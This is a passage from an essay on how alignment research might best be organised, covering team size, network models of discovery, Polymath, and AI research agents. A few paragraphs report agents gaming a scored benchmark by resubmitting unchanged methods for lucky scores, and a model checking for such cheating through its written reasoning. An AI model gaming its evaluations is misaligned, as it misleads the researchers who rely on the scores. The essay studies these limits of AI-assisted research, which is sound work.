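They also found that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. This may be because reviewers prefer safe proposals, or because small teams feel obliged to carry out the plan they were paid for. If either explanation is right, a funder who wants original alignment theory should worry less about a team's size than about whether it can change its plan halfway through a grant.

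### The dispute over the disruption index

Other researchers have since questioned whether the small-team effect exists, mainly because a long list of references lowers a paper's score. If the paper in the example above had cited more earlier work, 10 of the 30 later papers counted as citing it alone might also cite one of the extra references, and another 100 papers might cite only the extra references. The score would then be (20 − 20)/200, or zero, although the paper's contribution hadn't changed. Large teams tend to cite more references, so they may score lower for this reason.

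Reference lists have also grown over time. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. They object to other researchers' comparison of Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which scored 0.96, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which scored −0.017. The DNA paper cited 6 earlier works and the genome paper cited 452.

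In their own analysis of 7.8 million articles, Petersen and colleagues found that team size made very little difference, and that the effect became positive for teams of eight or more. They also noted that most papers score close to zero. Ranking papers by score, as Wu and colleagues had done, can therefore make a tiny difference look large.

The original group replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They reproduced the positive effect of team size on disruption but attributed it to counting citations for only five years. When they counted citations for ten years or more, small teams again scored higher on disruption, even after they controlled for the number of references. They argued that work by small teams often needs a decade or longer to be appreciated.

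Huang and Xie (October 2026) analyzed 47 million papers and reached the opposite conclusion in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They first deleted references at random from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same mix of long and short reference lists. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty.

This test may favour large teams, though, because Huang and Xie deleted references only from papers with more than one author. Deleting a reference tends to raise a paper's score, since later papers that cite the deleted work now seem to have ignored the paper's predecessors. Huang and Xie acknowledge this effect and present the test as a diagnostic, not as proof that larger teams cause more disruption.

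Huang and Xie also built a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The average rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They checked the index against six lists of work that experts had recognised as important, including Nobel Prize papers. A recognised paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list, compared with 26% to 79% of the time on the original index.

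This apparently decisive improvement may be partly because the new index gives high scores to papers with many citations, and both large teams and prizewinners get more citations on average. For example, a paper might have 20 references and 1,000 later citations, with each citing paper also citing exactly one of the references. For each reference, a different 150 papers cite it without citing the paper. The original index gives −0.25, because no one cites the paper without also citing one of its references. In the new index, each reference accounts for only 50 of the paper's 1,000 citations, so the score is (950 − 50)/1,150, or 0.78. If the paper had only 20 citations in the same pattern, it would score 0.11.

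For now, this research is a weak basis for preferring small or large teams, because the results depend on the measure used. It also covers only published work. A "team of one" in these data is a person who published alone, perhaps after years of conversation with colleagues, so even firm evidence favouring small teams would not support secrecy.

### How quickly should results spread?

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, told UChicago News in *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, used a simple model to show how researchers can do worse when they know about each other's results.

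He begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment. The old treatment is well understood, so using it teaches them nothing about whether the new one is better. Two of them, C and D, think the new treatment is probably better, so they try it. It is better, but both get disappointing results by chance. Everyone agrees that such a result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

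| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | Probability after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Each disappointing result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts with odds of about 1.94 to 1, and after two bad results they are 0.86 to 1, a probability of 46%. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, so nobody collects more evidence about the new one and they never discover their mistake. The chance of this was 16%. If D hadn't heard about C's result, D would still have given the new treatment a probability of about 56% and would have tried it again.

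The full model, which Zollman took from two economists, repeats this process:

1. Each researcher starts with a random belief about whether the new method is better.
2. Each uses the method they currently prefer and records how well it works.
3. Each looks at their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, then updates their belief by the usual rule of probability.
4. They continue until everyone has abandoned the new method, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

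Zollman ran this simulation 10,000 times for each of several networks, and the new method was always the better one. In one network, researchers stood in a ring and saw only the results of the two people beside them. In another, everyone saw everyone's results. Researchers in the ring were more likely to reach the right answer, but they took much longer.

He then tried every network of three to six researchers. The most reliable ones generally had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed methods in a highly connected group as in a sparse one. A sparse group was therefore more likely to have somebody still testing the new method when its results improved.

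This supports sparse contact but not isolation. In the model, a researcher who has given up on the right method can return to it only by hearing from somebody who hasn't, so one with no contacts would never return. The more reliable arrangement is also slower, and people who think dangerous AI is only a few years away may not have time for it.

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that stubbornness can work in the same way. His historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused them, but in 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause most ulcers. A few stubborn believers in the 1950s might have found this decades earlier. But in Zollman's model, researchers who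 are both stubborn and poorly informed about each other's results may never agree. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) similarly warns that mechanisms that preserve variety can do harm if they delay agreement on a successful theory.

### When sparse contact helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, asked how much Zollman's result depended on his choice of numbers. In his simulations, the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. They tried success rates of up to 70% for the new method, groups of 4 to 100 researchers, and batches of up to 6,000 trials per round.

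Sparse contact helped only when the problem was very hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and nearly equal methods. Otherwise the well-connected group was just as likely to reach the right answer and did so sooner.

If a researcher tries a new method 1,000 times and it works 50.1% of the time, there is about a 46% chance that it will succeed fewer than 500 times and look worse than the old one. If it works 55% of the time, the chance is less than one in a thousand, so there are hardly any misleading results to spread. Rosenstock and colleagues also noted that researchers can improve a difficult inquiry in ways that don't have the disadvantages of reducing communication. For example, they could collect more data before changing course.

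Experiments with people have given mixed results. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups of 16 search an imaginary landscape for oil, and groups whose networks spread information faster did better. In an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016), people had to combine several discoveries to reach the best solution, and partly connected groups did better because they kept different lines of work going. In a survey of the subject, Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex".

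Alignment theory looks like one of the hard cases, since it has few researchers and little evidence to separate rival approaches. As in the ulcer story, a discouraging result can end work on an approach before anyone has tested it properly. Many alignment theorists read the same two websites, so they learn about a failure at the same time. This is a reason for separate groups to keep pursuing different approaches for a while after the field has lost interest in them.

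The people in Zollman's model agree on what counts as a success, and if somebody keeps testing the better method, the evidence will eventually favour it. But an alignment theorist may work on a bad approach for ten years without ever getting a result that shows it is bad. Reducing contact between researchers would then preserve a variety of approaches without giving anyone a way to choose among them. It could also preserve bad approaches that an outsider's argument would have ended.

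### Sharing unfinished work in a contest

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani tested the timing of disclosure in a computational biology programming contest with 733 participants. The task was to analyse genetic sequences from the immune system, and a computer scored each program for accuracy and speed. Boudreau and Lakhani divided the participants into matched groups. In some groups, people could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, while in others they could see them only at the end.

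With early sharing, fewer people took part and they put in less effort, presumably because rivals could copy a good idea. Average performance was still higher, since people concentrated on the best-scoring approaches. The groups that kept their solutions private tried a wider range of approaches, and their results varied more.

This contest is unusually good evidence because the researchers assigned the programmers to different rules and gave everyone the same problem. Its main weakness here is that it was short. The programmers were also competing for prizes, so they had more reason to withhold their work than colleagues who just want somebody to solve the problem.

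The automatic score matters even more. It showed participants which solution was best, so copying that solution made sense. Without such a score, alignment theorists who share early drafts are likely to converge on whichever approach has the most persuasive author. Keeping drafts private doesn't guarantee variety either, as the overlap among the entries in ARC's contest suggests.

A mixed arrangement might get some of both benefits. For instance, several groups could work separately for six months, then publish everything and criticise each other's ideas. That would still count as open work.

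### The Polymath project

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, asked on his blog whether many people could solve a mathematical problem together in public. He proposed that participants post small ideas as they had them, even ones that were probably wrong, instead of going away to think for weeks. The project, called Polymath, began on 1 February.

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about something like noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Each square of the board is labelled with a string of 1s, 2s and 3s. A line is the three strings that fit a pattern such as 1∗2∗, where both stars stand for the same number. This pattern gives 1121, 1222 and 1323. According to the theorem, filling any fixed percentage of the squares, however small, always completes a line once the board has enough dimensions.

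Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991, using advanced methods from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof and had an idea of where to start. After 37 days, he announced that the participants had probably found such a proof. By then 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments. They published the proof in the *Annals of Mathematics* under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

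The participants included a schoolteacher and another Fields Medal winner, Terence Tao, but a fairly small group of experts did much of the work. Latecomers found it hard to catch up as the comments accumulated. Gowers had hoped for a much larger crowd, but the project was more like a very good research team that anyone could watch and join.

A single success, on a problem an expert picked because it seemed suitable, is weak evidence of how often this works. Later Polymath projects had mixed results. One, in 2010, worked on a problem of Paul Erdős about sequences of +1 and −1 and stalled without a proof. Five years later, Tao solved the problem using a simplification the project had found. A reader's comment on his blog had helped him see a connection to his other work. The failed project was still useful because its participants had left a public record.

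Another project shows how solitary and public work can complement each other. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who had worked on the problem alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath project reduced that number to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, working separately, used a different method to reduce it to 600, and a second round of the Polymath project combined the ideas to reach 246. Zhang and Maynard developed the main new ideas largely by themselves, but others could improve them quickly because both had made their results public.

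Alignment theorists could copy some of this. Polymath's participants posted fragments that others could check in a few minutes, and readers could see why an approach had failed. That would suit a well-defined question, such as whether a proposed theorem about debate is true, but would be harder when people don't agree about what a solution would look like. Everyone in the first Polymath project knew exactly what they were trying to prove and knew that it was true.

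### Choosing among many attempts

Researchers can judge patents by their citations and the contest entries by their scores, and mathematicians can check proofs. Alignment theorists have some proofs, but they often can't tell whether a theorem captures what they care about. This makes it risky to apply the argument for having many independent groups to alignment.

In the earlier example, ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each gave a 65% chance that at least one was right. But developers eventually have to rely on one of them. If nobody can tell which approaches are right and developers choose at random, they have a 10% chance of choosing correctly, the same as with a single approach. The table shows how that chance changes if critics can reject some of the wrong approaches and never reject a right one, and developers choose at random from the rest.

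| Wrong approaches that critics reject | Chance that developers choose a right one |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| 90% | 46% |
| All | 65% |

Better criticism and more variety therefore depend on each other. If a field has only one approach, critics can help only by showing that the field has nothing to rely on, which would be valuable if it persuaded developers to stop. Without good critics, having more approaches mostly gives researchers more ways to be wrong. Most of the studies above measure how well people produce or find good ideas when someone can eventually recognise them. Alignment theorists also have to work out how to recognise good ideas, and ARC's published counterexamples are one of the few methods they have tried in public on any scale.

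## Do AI research agents change the case for working alone?

Someone who works alone has only their own labour and, usually, few critics. AI agents might now provide more labour and more criticism. These agents are language models that can search the literature, write code and run experiments for hours or days with little supervision. One person could set dozens of them to work on an idea and ask dozens more to look for mistakes, without showing the idea to another human.

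Suppose again that the core problem takes 8 years of serial steps and 12 researcher-years of work that people can share. Without agents, one person would need 20 years, and the best team, which has six people, would need 10.75, including 0.75 years lost to coordination. If agents could do all the shareable work almost instantly, one person would need about 8 years, and six people would need about 8.75 because they would still have to coordinate. Agents could therefore make working alone the fastest option, if they can do the shareable work.

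### Ten failures with a score

The best evidence that they can comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a small model out of it:

1. Four agents surveyed the published methods.
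2. Five others worked in parallel. Each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test questions as training data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agent posted the result where the other four could see it and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

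Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. A method that raised a model from 60% to 90% on a test closed three quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, whose scores they combined with a geometric mean. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on two tests and nothing on the third therefore scored zero, where an ordinary average would have given 0.6. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

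For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, including one 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, each with at least a year in the field, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it.

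However, the researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored or improve them, while the agents scored roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the top score would be about 13 points too high. For these reasons, neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic, in its own summary, treats the result as a direct comparison. They take it as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

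Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

The agents are cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, plus computing costs. A human researcher cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

The agents also seem to have gained from open work. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the survey of published methods reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each comparison used single runs, so these differences could be due to chance. But 98% of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy built on one published technique. A person working alone with agents would also depend on what other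 people had published.

The team first posted this work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized". The narrower title is fairer because Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure. They give ELK as an example of a problem where people would find it hard to supervise the agents' work.

### Two papers their reviewers rejected

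Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that had no score. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and an additional computing budget for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would grade conference submissions.

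The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. They also began with hypotheses much like those behind the original papers. But they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

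In Zollman's model, a few disappointing results can lead a community to abandon the better method. The community can recover if somebody stubborn keeps working on it. A person who delegates early experiments to agents risks a similar mistake, and may never learn that the agents abandoned a good idea on the first afternoon.

The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, as people do too.

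Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of them. For now, the two studies are fairly consistent. Agents are good at improving a score but bad at deciding what would count as an answer, which is mostly what work on the core problem requires.

The person in charge would have to supply that judgment, which takes time. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote 1,601 short papers, taking a few days per failure. Reading them all at fifteen minutes each would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

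### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A theorist might avoid much of that reading if a computer could check the work. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form a computer can verify. If Lean accepts a proof, and nobody has added an extra axiom or left a step marked as unfinished, the conclusion follows from the definitions. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman points out that anyone who believes a theorem for this reason still relies on an authority. Lean is a very good authority, but only on whether the conclusion follows from the definitions.

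| Possible problem | Does Lean catch it? |
|---|---|
| A step in the formal proof doesn't follow | Yes |
| The formal statement isn't what the author meant | No |
| The written paper contains a different argument | No |
| The theorem assumes something false about the real system | No |
| The proof uses other people's ideas without credit | No |

The last problem has already come up. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI released in August 2026 used recent ideas from other mathematicians without citing them properly.

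Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of a mismatch between a paper and its Lean proof. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised this as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true, but the Lean proof doesn't support the original argument.

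They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced in September that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about these equations. At one point, the estimate in the paper is stronger than the one proved in the Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

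Mathematicians can agree on what a theorem is supposed to state. In *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the Lean statement of a new result about the Riemann zeta function is only nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's public library. Alignment theorists have no comparable library definition of "deceive" or "harm", so someone who asked an agent to prove that an AI is honest could get a valid proof of a statement that doesn't capture honesty.

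Still, Lean changes what a lone theorist needs from other people. It can check a proof line by line, as Katz did for Wiles, but the theorist needs another reader to think of cases the definition gets wrong. That reader only has to see the definitions and the theorem, which the theorist could show to a few people in an afternoon.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger release from the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, out of about 4,000 problems the model had attempted. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

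OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. It also revised 14 others. A sign error had ruined an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two relied on it. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

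Other mistakes could spread in the same way. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote.

Independent checking has been slow since then. Someone outside OpenAI reran the Lean check on the zeta function result, and it passed. But in late November, Infobae still reported that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected that most of the results would be right or fixable, but that some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

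On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One would overturn a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. The experts studying it include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the experts stressed that taking part didn't mean they had certified the proof. OpenAI withheld another of the proofs, which is 1,147 pages long, while five physicists decided what to do with it.

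Mathematics has thousands of trained readers and agreed standards of proof, but one company's model still produced results much faster than people could absorb them. An alignment theorist with a similar system would fall behind sooner and would have fewer readers to ask for help.

### Many copies of one critic

Agents could do some of that reading themselves, but copies of one model aren't independent critics. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that agents with the same weights and training data may make mistakes that are more correlated than people's. They argue that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it, because people and agents may both miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a system that isn't safe.

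Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging scores from many copies. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of 100 copies is only about as informative as averaging two independent scores. With a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent is about nine. Nobody has good figures for this correlation in alignment theory, and it probably differs between algebra slips and bad definitions.

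Chen and colleagues had to trust Claude Opus 4.8 to check its own research for cheating. The model confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods, most of them agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to mention such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not do so.

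The obvious precaution of using a second company's model may help less than one would hope. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new system failed in almost all the same ways. They also couldn't tell how good the AI reviewers were. The reviewers had rightly refused to accept two bad papers, but nobody had tested whether they would accept a good one.

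A researcher with no other readers is still much better off with an AI reviewer than with none. It can catch false steps and obvious gaps at any hour, in any number of bad drafts. But it is a poor substitute for a philosopher or engineer who starts from different assumptions, and such easy criticism could lead a solitary researcher to believe their work has been tested more thoroughly than it has.

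### Will agents help safety research as much?

Agents may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. They expect some failures to appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and studying those will take long, expensive experiments. Other failures will be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

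In the earlier example, alignment took 20 years and dangerous AI took 15. If agents cut the time for alignment by 30% and the time for dangerous AI by half, the times become 14 and 7.5 years, and the shortfall grows from 5 years to 6.5. A theorist who refuses to use agents won't prevent this. A better response is to turn more of alignment into problems that agents can score. Some of the theory is already close to that form, since a conjecture about debate is a statement in complexity theory, and Lean could check a proof of it. It is much harder to automate finding out whether real questions have the stable arguments that the debate theorem requires.

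### Who gets the best agents

Anyone with a modest budget can rent agents, and Anthropic has released the software that ran Chen and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it was offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Meta reported that mathematicians had solved five open problems using its ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

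But companies use their strongest systems internally first. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported on 21 September that a model the company had begun training in late August, which outsiders could not use, had already solved more than 100 open problems. In alignment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and within about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This may be the most useful experiment in their paper, and only someone with access to Anthropic's unreleased models could have done it. If agents do make solitary work practical, employees of a few companies may benefit most, and their results are often not made public.

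Unequal access may also discourage openness among those who lack it. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes Constantin Kogler, a young mathematician in Princeton. After GPT-6 Astra found a proof of a conjecture, Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting it. Then OpenAI published a proof from its unreleased model, and Kogler posted his own paper four hours later. Another mathematician told reporters that people had become more reluctant to share unfinished work because they feared someone else would solve the problem first. Alignment theorists also need jobs and grants, so they may react the same way even if they care less about priority.

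Agents also complicate the case for secrecy. A researcher who hides an idea from colleagues because it might advance capabilities, and then develops it with a company's agents, has sent it to the servers of a company that builds powerful AI. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it, and the dispute remains publicly unresolved. Researchers could keep their ideas off company servers by running a freely downloadable model on their own machines, but that model would probably be weaker.
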